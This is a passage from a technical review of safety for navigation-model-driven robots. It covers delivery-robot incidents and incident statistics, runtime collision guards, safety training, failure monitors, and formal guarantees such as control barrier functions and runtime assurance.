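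Aaviksoo attributed the misread signal to poor evening light, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light and how the different signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. The sensor fault matters most for safety assurance because engineers expect sensors to fail and can plan for it, whereas a developer may not foresee a distribution shift such as an awkwardly placed advertisement. A robot that detected the fault could have waited at the kerb and asked a person to check the signal. In the reported account, Starship did not make clear whether the robot detected the fault or whether anyone was watching remotely.

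Estonia's clocks had gone back an hour the day before, which may also have contributed. The evening rush hour was now fully dark, whereas at 6 p.m. on the previous Friday it had still been dusk. The change could have created an unfamiliar combination of darkness, heavy traffic and a bright advertisement at that junction. Darkness alone is an unlikely explanation, because Starship's robots have worked through many Estonian winters.

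In 2017, when staff still walked behind Starship's robots during tests, a company spokesman called intersections the main concern, according to *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks* in The Guardian (Nigeria). For example, he said, the robot could not detect places where cars may turn right on a red light. In April 2020, one of Tallinn's delivery robots struck the wheel of a turning bus, without injuring anyone.

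After the October collision, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Rerouting is a sensible first response, and an operator can apply it to a whole fleet at once. However, it removes only one place from the operating domain and doesn't address other crossings with bright signs behind the lights.

### Harm without contact

The people hurt in Tallinn were inside the bus, and the robot touched none of them. If the driver had braked a little harder and stopped short of the robot, the passengers could have fallen in the same way without a collision. Habitat's contact flag would have stayed at zero, and so would the human collision rate in a benchmark such as Social-VLN.

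The robot would even have scored well on some existing metrics. SocNav Bench's compliance metric counts marked crossings as permitted ground whatever the colour of the light, so a robot that drives out in front of a bus on a crossing is not penalised if it still reaches its goal.

Checking the distance to the nearest obstacle would have helped little either. The crossing was presumably clear when the robot left the kerb. A bus at 40 kilometres per hour covers 11 metres in a second, so a guard that reacts only to obstacles within half a metre would have had less than a twentieth of a second. Stopping then would have left the robot in the bus's path. To prevent this accident, the robot would have had to read the signal correctly, estimate the bus's speed from far away, or stay on the kerb.

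To include this hazard in a benchmark, developers would have to simulate traffic that reacts to the robot and measure how hard other road users have to brake or swerve. Simulators for self-driving cars already model reactive traffic. Navigation benchmarks mostly leave it out because they grew from indoor tasks, which involve no heavy vehicles.

### Two legal claims and a blocked pavement

A 73-year-old Arizona woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported the suit in July 2026, along with a New Jersey man's plan to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company because, he alleges, a robot struck him while he was riding a bicycle. These are claims by one side, and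 neither report establishes what the robots did.

Physical trials seldom test what a robot does after the first impact, which is the issue raised by the Arizona allegation. In the VLN-SAFE simulations, some agents kept pushing against obstacles. That is a good reason to test whether a robot backs away from a person it has knocked over, though it is not evidence about the Arizona robot, which may run different software. If the case goes to trial, the most useful evidence would be the robot's camera images, its motor commands and a record of whether a remote operator was in control.

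On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a group of Coco delivery robots crowding the pavement. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). By this account, the fault was in how the fleet was deployed. Each robot may have followed its own route correctly and avoided every obstacle while the group still blocked the pavement, which can force a wheelchair user into the road.

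No test of a single robot can reveal such a fault. It also undermines the common assumption in reliability statistics that runs are independent. A hundred robots that receive the same faulty update can all fail within hours, so a hundred days without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability when the robots share software than when they are unrelated.

In March 2026, delivery robots in Chicago and in Valence crashed into bus shelters and shattered their glass panels, without injuring anyone. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) attributes the crashes to failures of the robots' AI navigation systems, but the summary is AI-generated. The explanation is plausible because LiDAR and depth cameras are known to have trouble with glass. A remote operator who misjudged a gap on a delayed video feed could also break a panel.

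### Incidents without a denominator

To find out how dangerous a fleet is, an assessor needs a rate:

incident rate = number of incidents / exposure

Exposure is usually measured as distance driven, though the number of crossings would be a better measure for incidents at junctions. Operators announce total deliveries, and sometimes total distance, but they seldom publish incidents and exposure for the same robots over the same period. Without both figures, a rise in news reports of incidents is hard to interpret. If a fleet doubles its annual distance while its incident rate per mile falls by 30%, the number of incidents still rises by 40%.

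The incident count, the numerator of the rate, is unreliable too. The press covers incidents that someone films or that end up in court, and a bruised shin on a quiet street may never reach a reporter. Even the well-documented Tallinn case has no stable injury count. Two days after the collision, the figure was "up to nine". By 1 November, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) gave it as nine, and by 6 November Wilkins gave it as "at least nine". An assessor also has to decide whether to count Tallinn as one incident or nine injuries, which changes its contribution to the rate ninefold.

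Even complete records would leave a lot of uncertainty, because serious incidents are rare. If a fleet drove 10 million miles with one injury-causing incident, the best estimate would be 0.1 incidents per million miles, but the standard 95% interval would run from about 0.0025 to 0.56, with the upper bound more than 200 times the lower.

Counting near misses could narrow this range, since they happen far more often than injuries. If the same fleet logged 100 occasions on which a robot came too close to a moving person, the interval for that rate would extend only about 20% either way. The company could then see within months whether a software update had raised or lowered the rate. Near misses predict injuries well only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant, and it may not. For example, a robot that learns to keep further from adults might still behave badly around dogs on leads.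 But near-miss counts would be a large improvement on press clippings, and robots with cameras and range sensors can collect much of this data automatically.

Public registers partly make up for the missing disclosures. The Machine Record links each case to its sources and invites the companies it names to reply. For the Tallinn case, it lists four press reports and notes that no regulator or court document is attached. Such a register is useful for finding hazards and checking conflicting accounts, but one built from news reports cannot show how far robots drove without incident.

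### Why the figures for driverless cars do not transfer

Crashes involving driverless cars are much better documented. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the distance its cars drive, and US rules require such companies to report crashes. Researchers can therefore compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven through January of that year, Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 92% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark.

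That is strong evidence for Waymo's cars but almost none for pavement robots. The cars combine LiDAR, radar and cameras with detailed maps of the streets they serve, whereas many navigation foundation models are built to run on a single colour camera. Cars also meet most pedestrians at crossings, while delivery robots pass them within arm's reach for the whole trip. The robots are much lighter and slower, so their accidents are more likely to cause a fall or a bruise than a death.

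Delivery robots also lack a human benchmark. Police records and traffic surveys make it possible to estimate how often human drivers injure someone per mile, but nobody keeps equivalent figures for people who deliver food on foot. Comparing injuries per delivery may make more sense, because a robot often replaces a trip by car or moped. In those cases it could still be the safer choice, even if it bumps into pedestrians more often than a courier on foot would.

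Starship's robots have driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with Waymo's cars. If Starship's nine million deliveries averaged a mile in each direction, its robots have driven about 18 million miles, nearly a third of the distance in Waymo's study. A city would learn far more from a full log of contacts, near misses and remote takeovers over those miles than from another million deliveries.

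## Experiments with collision guards, safety training and failure monitors

Engineers can make an existing navigation model safer by adding a runtime guard, training the model further to avoid contact, or attaching a monitor that raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. Guards have the strongest results so far. In simulation, one guard removed most contact and helped robots reach their goals. Another prevented every collision in 60 trials in which people stepped in front of a slow physical robot. The best-documented training method for navigation made long, repeated contact much rarer but increased the share of runs with any contact. Researchers have tested monitors almost entirely on robot arms.

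### Why a model's own scores give poor warning

Before designing their guard, Pham and colleagues looked for a signal that could warn of contact. They ran the VLN-SAFE agents with blocking and recorded, for each decision, whether the robot made contact within the next three moves. They rated each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a decision that led to contact than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

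Some of the signals came from the agents themselves, such as the margin between an agent's first and second choices, or its likelihood of stopping. On R2R-CE, these signals had AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.67. An AUROC of 0.30 is as informative as 0.70 if the signal is reversed, but the direction differed between agents, so a guard built on these signals would need separate tuning for each one.

The weak results make sense because the scores mainly reflect how well a move fits the instruction. A route through a doorway can score highly even when the robot is standing 5 centimetres too far to the left. Depth images come much closer to measuring the cause of contact. The gap they showed between the robot's body and the nearest surface at the end of the next move predicted contact with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

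Movement history scored even higher, at 0.86 to 0.98. This signal checks whether the robot is about to repeat a forward move that has already failed from the same spot. Agents often push against the same obstacle repeatedly, and all but one of the flagged moves ended in contact. However, the signal can't warn of the first contact. At places where nothing had yet blocked the robot, depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85, while the agents' own scores reached only 0.48 to 0.65.

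On R2R-CE, only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the agent rated nearly as highly. A guard can therefore rarely fall back on the agent's second choice and has to supply its own escape movement.

### How the VLN-SAFE guard works

The guard sits between the agent and the simulator and leaves the agent's network unchanged.

1. The agent proposes a move. Turns and stops go ahead unchecked, because neither can cause contact in Habitat.
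2. The guard compares a forward move with its memory of blocked moves, which holds every position and heading from which the robot tried to advance and moved less than 1 centimetre. If the new move matches one of them, the guard vetoes it.
3. The guard then uses the current depth images to estimate the robot's clearance at the end of the move. If the clearance is below 5 centimetres, it vetoes the move.
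4. After a veto, the guard checks headings at 15-degree intervals, up to 90 degrees to either side, and picks the smallest turn that leaves two clear steps ahead. The robot turns and takes one step, which has to pass the same checks. If no heading is clear, the robot only turns towards the most open space.
5. The agent takes over again and makes a new decision from there.

If the agent had already planned to stop after the vetoed move, the guard simply stops the robot.

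An overcautious guard could trap the robot, so Pham and colleagues capped the depth vetoes. After three vetoes in a row, the guard lets flagged moves through until the agent proposes a clear one. After 12 in an episode, it stops using the depth veto altogether. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a hospital robot should stop and call for help instead of driving at something its sensors have flagged. The caps had little effect on the results, since at most 3% of the remaining contact steps came from moves they let through.

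### Less contact and more arrivals

The table shows the effect on R2R-CE with blocking.

| Agent | Success, without and with guard | Successful and free of contact, without and with guard | Contact steps per episode, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
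| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

The guard removed 62% to 98% of contact steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, although it determined only 8% to 20% of the robot's moves. Most of the gain in success came from freeing stuck robots. For every agent except StreamVLN, runs that got stuck without the guard accounted for at least 93% of the net gain.

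Part of ETPNav's gain only makes up for the loss of its Tryout recovery routine, which the team had switched off. ETPNav succeeded in 49.7% of RxR-CE episodes with the guard and 54.8% with Tryout, although the two figures come from different sets of episodes. Unlike Tryout, the guard can block a move before the first contact.

Even with the collision guard, between 27% and 56% of successful runs included contact, depending on the agent. The number of separate contacts rose for three of the five agents (from 3.4 to 6.3 per episode for OmniNav) because the guard broke long presses into several short touches. Shorter touches are an improvement if the obstacle is a cupboard, but if it is a person, each additional contact could hurt them.

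When sliding was allowed, contact seldom stopped the robot, and the guard had no clear effect on success. But it raised the share of episodes that were both successful and contact-free by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

### What a perfect predictor would add

Pham and colleagues also ran ETP-R1 with parts of the guard removed or replaced. In the last row of the table, the guard checks each move against the simulator's navigation mesh, so it can predict contact perfectly.

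| Version of the guard | Success | Successful and free of contact | Contact steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Memory of blocked moves only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth veto only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Full guard | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Full guard, 10-centimetre clearance | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.3 |
| Perfect predictor | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

The memory accounts for nearly all of the gain in success, and the depth veto accounts for all of the gain in contact-free success. A buyer who looked only at success rates would therefore miss the benefit of depth cameras.

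With perfect prediction and the same escape turns and caps, about 98% of successful runs were free of contact. The main weakness is therefore perception. About half of the contact steps that remained with the full guard happened during escapes, when the robot touched an edge that the depth images did not show.

Nobody has tried this guard on a physical robot. It needs depth images from all around the robot, which came from a ring of 12 simulated cameras. It also matches positions to within a centimetre, which would be difficult with drifting odometry. Habitat lets the guard cancel a step before it begins, whereas a real robot already in motion needs room to brake. Moving people would also cause problems, because if someone briefly blocked a doorway, the guard would keep vetoing that move for the rest of the episode.

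### A guard on three physical robots

Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested a guard on real hardware. CARE needs no range sensor. A pretrained network estimates depth from the colour image that the navigation model also receives, and CARE then treats every nearby obstacle as if it pushed the planned waypoints away. The strength of each push is

push = 1/*d*³

where *d* is the distance between the waypoint and the obstacle, so halving the distance makes the push eight times stronger. CARE finds the waypoint with the strongest total push and rotates the whole path accordingly, up to a fixed limit. If the new path starts with a sharp turn, the robot first turns on the spot, which brings the ground ahead into view before it drives there.

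The team added CARE to NoMaD and ViNT on three small robots, all limited to 0.2 metres per second. Each combination of robot and model made ten runs down a 24-metre corridor with 15 boxes that did not appear in the stored route images. On the LoCoBot, CARE cut collisions to zero, from 0.7 per run with NoMaD and 0.4 with ViNT. Collisions fell by 80% to 88% on the RoboMaster and by 50% to 57% on the TurtleBot4. The share of runs that reached the goal rose by 30 to 50 percentage points in every combination.

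Much of the difference between robots came from their cameras. The LoCoBot has a fisheye lens that covers 170 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for the TurtleBot4. The RoboMaster's camera sits at the front and passes an obstacle before the body finishes turning, so the robot's side can hit the obstacle after it leaves the camera's view.

In the tests most relevant to safety, a person stepped in from the side, overtook the LoCoBot and stopped in front of it, or walked straight towards it. The robot collided in 55 of 60 trials without CARE and in none of 60 with it, which puts the true collision rate with CARE in these situations below about 5%. This is impressive for a guard without a range sensor, but the robot moved at only 0.2 metres per second. A robot at normal indoor speed would have much less time to react.

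Kim and colleagues acknowledge that depth estimates can be wrong on glass and other reflective surfaces, and that CARE may be unable to correct a path that leads straight at an obstacle. CARE also relies on the same single camera as the model, so a smeared lens could disable both.

### Whether a guard costs progress

Collision guards have mostly not made robots less useful in tests so far, contrary to a common objection. VLN-SAFE's guard raised success in tests with blocking and left it about the same in tests with sliding, and robots with CARE reached their destinations more often. Contact was a major obstacle to progress in both the blocking tests and the corridor runs, so a guard that prevented or ended contact helped the robot arrive.

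Guards slow robots down. CARE lengthened paths by at most about 4%, but runs took up to 24% more time. With ViNT on the RoboMaster, the average run went from 126 to 156 seconds. For most deliveries within a hospital, fewer collisions are worth an extra half minute.

A guard can reduce task success when it vetoes safe moves. Pham and colleagues tried a version that remembered the last eight depth images. It resulted in less contact than the standard guard, but success fell from 57.4% to 55.2%, probably because the guard reacted to outdated obstacle points. Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem with MonoNav, an earlier system that builds a 3D map from estimated depth and often fails to complete its task because it avoids obstacles so cautiously.

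Larger margins could also reduce progress. In VLN-SAFE, raising the required clearance from 2 to 20 centimetres did not reduce success, but the simulated robot was only 20 centimetres wide. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 15 centimetres to spare on each side of an 80-centimetre doorway. It could pass with a 10-centimetre margin, but a guard that always required 50 centimetres, which might be sensible near a toddler, would block it. A practical guard therefore probably has to distinguish people from door frames, which neither of these guards does.

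### Training with blocked contact

*VeSTA*, a method from He and colleagues, is meant to make the model itself avoid contact. It doesn't alter DualVLN's large model, which marks the next point, and changes only how the robot gets to that point.

The first part of VeSTA retrains DualVLN's small path network by reinforcement learning. From one saved moment in the simulator, the robot tries the first four steps of two different paths with sliding turned off. Each path earns the reward

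*r* = λ_p*P* − λ_c*C* − λ_u*U*

where *P* measures progress, *C* how often the robot made contact, and *U* other risks such as getting stuck. The λ values are weights. A path also loses 100 points if it makes contact, comes within 15 centimetres of an obstacle or makes no progress. Training then favours the better path.

The method scores each path only relative to the other, so the better one gets about the same boost whether it was slightly or much better. If both paths hit the sofa, this part of the training still favours the one that hit it less.

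The second part is a separate network that learns from such trials to rank candidate paths. After training, the network still ranks paths, and the robot follows the highest-ranked one. The network needs only colour images, so the physical robot needs no extra sensor.

On R2R-CE with blocking, the share of steps with contact fell from 34.0% to 12.7%. Most of the improvement came from the ranking network, which cut the rate to 14.3% on its own, while the retrained path network alone cut it only to 29.7%. The success rate rose from 51.5% to 53.6%, which could be due to chance.

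VeSTA mainly reduced prolonged contact with obstacles. The share of episodes with contact on more than half of the steps fell from 13.4% with the original DualVLN to 0.3%. However, the share with no contact at all also fell, from 66.6% to 57.6%. He and colleagues suggest that longer successful runs may give the robot more chances to brush against something. The original DualVLN was therefore better at avoiding contact entirely, which matters if the first touch could cause harm, as it could with a frail patient.

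A ranking network also depends on the paths it has to choose from. In logs from an earlier version, the network had at least one path that made progress without contact or getting stuck in only 37.6% of decisions. It nearly always picked such a path when there was one. When there wasn't, a guard could still have stopped or turned the robot, which the ranking network can't do.

He and colleagues then ran both models on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, with 20 instructions in each setting. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without touching anything.

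| Setting | DualVLN | VeSTA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 80% | 95% |
| Bedroom | 55% | 65% |
| Room to room | 30% | 45% |

VeSTA succeeded more often in all three settings, but its overall advantage of 13 percentage points over 60 runs per model is uncertain (95% interval −4 to 31). Getting lost and hitting something both counted as failures, so the extra successes may not all come from better obstacle avoidance. No people were in the area and the training scenes were static, so the trials provide no evidence about how the models handle moving people.

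### Limits on average harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a model under an explicit limit on unsafe behaviour instead of folding safety into a single reward. The problem has the form

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost of any unsafe event at that step, E is the average over many runs, and *d* is the limit. In practice, such methods subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

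The team also provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour during training, so that the model would encounter hazards that are rare in ordinary runs. On long tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, a combined measure of safety violations fell by 83.58% and task performance rose by 3.85%. These results suggest that safety training need not make a robot less capable. But the measure adds together several kinds of unsafe event, so it does not show how often the robot would hit a person.

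A limit on the average also allows rare but severe failures. A robot can meet a limit of 0.1 contacts per run by touching something once in every ten runs, or by hitting something ten times in one run out of a hundred. *VLSA* (2025) also objects that nothing enforces the limit once the robot is in use. Training makes unsafe movements less likely, but the robot still carries out any that the network outputs.

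*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses the first problem during training. A second network learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress when the robot is well inside the safe region and recovery when it is near the edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by an average of 57% and raised task success by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The classical version of this calculation can support proofs of safety, but those proofs do not apply to a learned estimate. The second network also learns from safety scores from a vision-language model, so its training may not cover hazards that the vision-language model fails to detect.

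### Reading a model's internal activations

An agent's scores for its options predict contact poorly, but Pham and colleagues note that its hidden layers may still contain useful information. Researchers have tested a similar idea on robot-arm models, using monitors that read activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, to predict whether the robot will fail its task.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the activations from a VLA's last layer into a failure score. It sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which here means recording the scores of successful runs and choosing a limit that, say, 95% of those runs never cross. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, at most about 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm.

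The better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78 in simulation on tasks outside its training data. On a physical arm, no monitor in the comparison scored above 0.64 on such tasks, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. False alarms also exceeded the chosen limit on three of the five benchmarks, because unfamiliar tasks produced a different range of scores. This matters for navigation because developers promote foundation models for use in unfamiliar places.

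Progress Probes need no examples of failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a linear formula that estimates from the activations of π0.5 how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this with the normal schedule:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/μ)

where *t* is the time so far and μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates 0.8, the score is 0.3, and a high enough score triggers an alarm.

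The next table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by different points in a simulated run, with the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs triggered a false alarm. One of the two versions of SAFE also uses earlier activations.

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
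| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

Even the best monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the run. That may be early enough to call someone to help a lost robot, but preventing an imminent collision with a child requires a warning within a fraction of a second.

False alarms also matter more as models improve. If a robot fails on 5 errands in 100, Progress Probes would catch about three of the failures and raise about five false alarms. If it fails on 1 in 100, nearly nine alarms in ten would be false, and staff might well start to ignore them.

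On a physical arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.60 for the better version of SAFE. Each single-task result comes from only 20 runs, and the results vary a lot. On the task of pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 after training on all six tasks but 0.84 when that task was left out of its training, the opposite of what one would expect.

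These monitors may not transfer easily from robot arms to navigation. They learn to predict whether a robot will complete its task, so a robot that clips a table and still arrives would count as a success. Routes also vary much more in length than a task like putting a knife in a bowl, so a normal schedule is harder to define. A robot that correctly waits for someone to pass would fall behind that schedule and could trigger a false alarm.

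VeSTA's ranking network provides some early evidence from navigation. In 419 simulated episodes, its collision-risk score distinguished runs with contact from those without (AUROC 0.88). He et al. calculated the AUROC after the runs and did not test the score as an alarm.

A monitor can also check a proposed action before the robot carries it out, much as a guard does. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this for a simulated arm and to request another action from the model if the first looked bad. Success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, and the checker let through only 2% of invalid actions. But whether an action counted as invalid depended largely on a learned estimate of how well it would turn out, so the 2% is not a rate of missed collisions.

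Speed is another limitation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safety check can delay a correct decision until it is useless. The VLN-SAFE guard takes 8.5 milliseconds per move, while Pre-VLA takes about 184. At half a metre per second, a robot that kept moving during a Pre-VLA check would travel about 9 centimetres, which is more than the VLN-SAFE guard's 5-centimetre margin.

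## What mathematical safety guarantees assume

Most of the guards and monitors tested so far are backed by past performance rather than proofs. Control engineers and statisticians can sometimes prove that a robot will never hit an obstacle, or that it will make a certain error with at most a chosen probability, as long as certain assumptions hold. The weak point is almost always an assumption rather than the mathematics. For a robot steered by camera, the hardest assumption to satisfy is usually that the software accurately represents the robot's surroundings.

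### Room to stop

The simplest guarantee concerns stopping distance. A robot that moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a* comes to rest after

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The robot can stop in time if every obstacle is stationary and farther away than *d*. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared travels half a metre while braking. With a 0.1-second decision cycle, it needs 0.6 metres in total; with a two-second cycle, it needs 2.5 metres. The last column of the table also includes the distance a person walking towards the robot covers while the robot reacts and brakes.

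| Reaction time | Example | Room needed, standing obstacle | Room needed, person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Robostral Navigate's vision-language model | 2.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 0.5 s | NavFoM on its remote server, at its slowest | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.1 s | ABot-N0's onboard controller | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |

A robot that had to stay 5.5 metres away from anyone walking towards it would hardly move in a busy ward.

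Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more general version with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their result covers curved paths and any choice of speed limit and braking rate. If the robot may accelerate at up to *A* before its next decision, the clear distance has to exceed

*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

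where *b* is the braking rate and *ε* is the longest possible time between decisions. With *A* = 0, this is the stopping distance above. A robot that may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared throughout a two-second cycle could reach 3 metres per second before its next decision, and would need 8.5 metres.

The proof depends on knowing the braking rate. If a wet floor halves that rate, the braking part of the distance doubles. The proof also requires an upper limit on *ε*. Mitsch and colleagues point out that without one, the robot would not be safe, because its control software might never run.

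Large models have the most trouble meeting the limit on *ε*. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports measured inference times of 150 milliseconds for π0.5 and 206 for SmolVLA. For π0, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists estimates from 3.2 milliseconds on a local data-centre processor to 273 on a slow cloud server over a 4G connection. These are typical values, not upper limits, and a reaction can take longer than one inference. If a toddler steps out just after the camera takes a frame, the model has to finish processing that frame before it starts on one that shows the child, so SmolVLA could take about 0.4 seconds to react. Models that output several moves at once may follow an outdated plan for even longer. When the model runs in the cloud, delays also vary with the network, a problem that *AsyncShield* (2026) aims to reduce. If the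 connection is lost, the delay has no upper limit.

Some developers design their systems to tolerate the delay. *TIC-VLA* (2026) trains a fast policy to act on late output from a language model without waiting for it. This is a good way to steer, but protective stopping has to run on the robot, in a component separate from the language model, with a short, guaranteed cycle and its own measurement of distance. Faster processors will shorten the robot's stopping distance when it relies on the language model, but they won't guarantee that the model's next output arrives on time.

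### Control barrier functions

A stopping rule only decides whether to brake. A control barrier function, whose theory *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out, also determines how far a command has to change to remain safe. The engineer describes the situation by a state *x*, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the obstacles, and chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is at least 0 in every safe state. The controller then has to satisfy

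d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*(*x*)

where *γ* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays in one. A filter applies this to a navigation model by finding the command closest to the model's own that meets the condition. Safe commands pass through unchanged.

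Take a robot that drives straight at a wall and has to stay half a metre away. If *d* is its distance from the wall, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. Driving forward at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5)

With *γ* = 1 per second, the speed limit is 2.5 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, so a command of 1 metre per second passes. The filter starts to slow the robot at 1.5 metres. The limit drops to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. The robot keeps getting closer to the half-metre line but doesn't cross it.

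This works only if the engineer knows how the robot responds to commands. With *γ* = 3, the filter allows full speed until the robot is 83 centimetres from the wall and then requires braking of 3 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared stops 33 centimetres from the wall, inside the forbidden zone. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to robots whose motion deviates somewhat from the model. Engineers can measure such deviations well for a slow wheeled base, but this is harder for legged robots.

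The filter also needs an accurate value of *d*. If a network that estimates depth from camera images overestimates every distance by 20%, the robot stops 42 centimetres from the wall instead of 50, and a slightly larger margin fixes the problem. But if the wall is glass and the network outputs the distance to the room behind it, the filter allows full speed until impact. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the perception error a filter can tolerate, and tests the method on a simulated Segway. The calculation is useful when errors have a known upper bound, which is plausible for a laser scanner facing a solid wall, but nobody can give a comparable bound for a network that sometimes misses an obstacle entirely.

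An experiment by Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, gives an idea of how much imperfect knowledge weakens a barrier filter. The team ran ViNT and two other camera-only policies in simulated copies of three real places, each with a person walking about. Without a filter, 53.0% of runs were free of collisions. A barrier filter raised this to 91.5%. It read positions from the simulator, but only for obstacles that the robot's camera had recently captured. Most of the remaining collisions were with the person. The filter had to estimate the person's current speed, and it ignored them if they hadn't appeared in the last few sampled frames. A network trained to imitate this filter from colour images alone reached 86.1%.

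The network takes only 9 milliseconds per command on the robot's own computer, which easily meets the requirement for a short cycle. On a real robot, it raised the number of collision-free runs from 39 of 90 to 71 of 90, a large improvement for a filter with no range sensor. But the network has no proof of its own, because it approximates a filter that solves the barrier condition, without a guarantee that its output satisfies that condition. Yoo and colleagues also trained a separate network for each place and left unfamiliar places to future work.

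These assumptions are much easier to meet in a factory. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Tonola and colleagues, 2026), a camera and a radar track a person beside a ceiling-mounted robot arm in Parma. The filter uses the person's position, speed and acceleration, and updates its prediction 500 times a second. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm stops, and keeps a minimum gap of 25 centimetres to allow for prediction error. A robot moving through unfamiliar homes with a single onboard camera has a far less complete view of the people around it.

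Sometimes no command satisfies the condition, for example when one person approaches a robot from the front and another from behind. Parma and colleagues' robot arm then brakes as hard as it can. Runtime assurance addresses what a mobile robot should do in the same situation.

### Runtime assurance and the trouble with stopping

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller run as long as a simpler, verified system can take over in time. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It works in a loop:

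1. The unverified controller, here the navigation model, proposes a command.
2. A verified monitor checks whether the robot would still be in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
3. If so, the command goes through. If not, a switch hands control to the fallback.
4. The model regains control once the robot is well inside the safe region again.

This approach is attractive because the proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and not the model, which can have eight billion parameters and behave unpredictably. For a robot facing a wall, the fallback could be full braking. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to switch to braking before the robot's distance from the wall falls below 0.6 metres.

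A small verified region reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the region certified for the fallback limits what the unverified controller can do. If engineers have verified braking only up to half a metre per second, the model can never drive faster than that. Their design has several fallbacks and determines during the run which is safe in the current context. In path-following tests, it kept a mobile robot safe despite injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitation.

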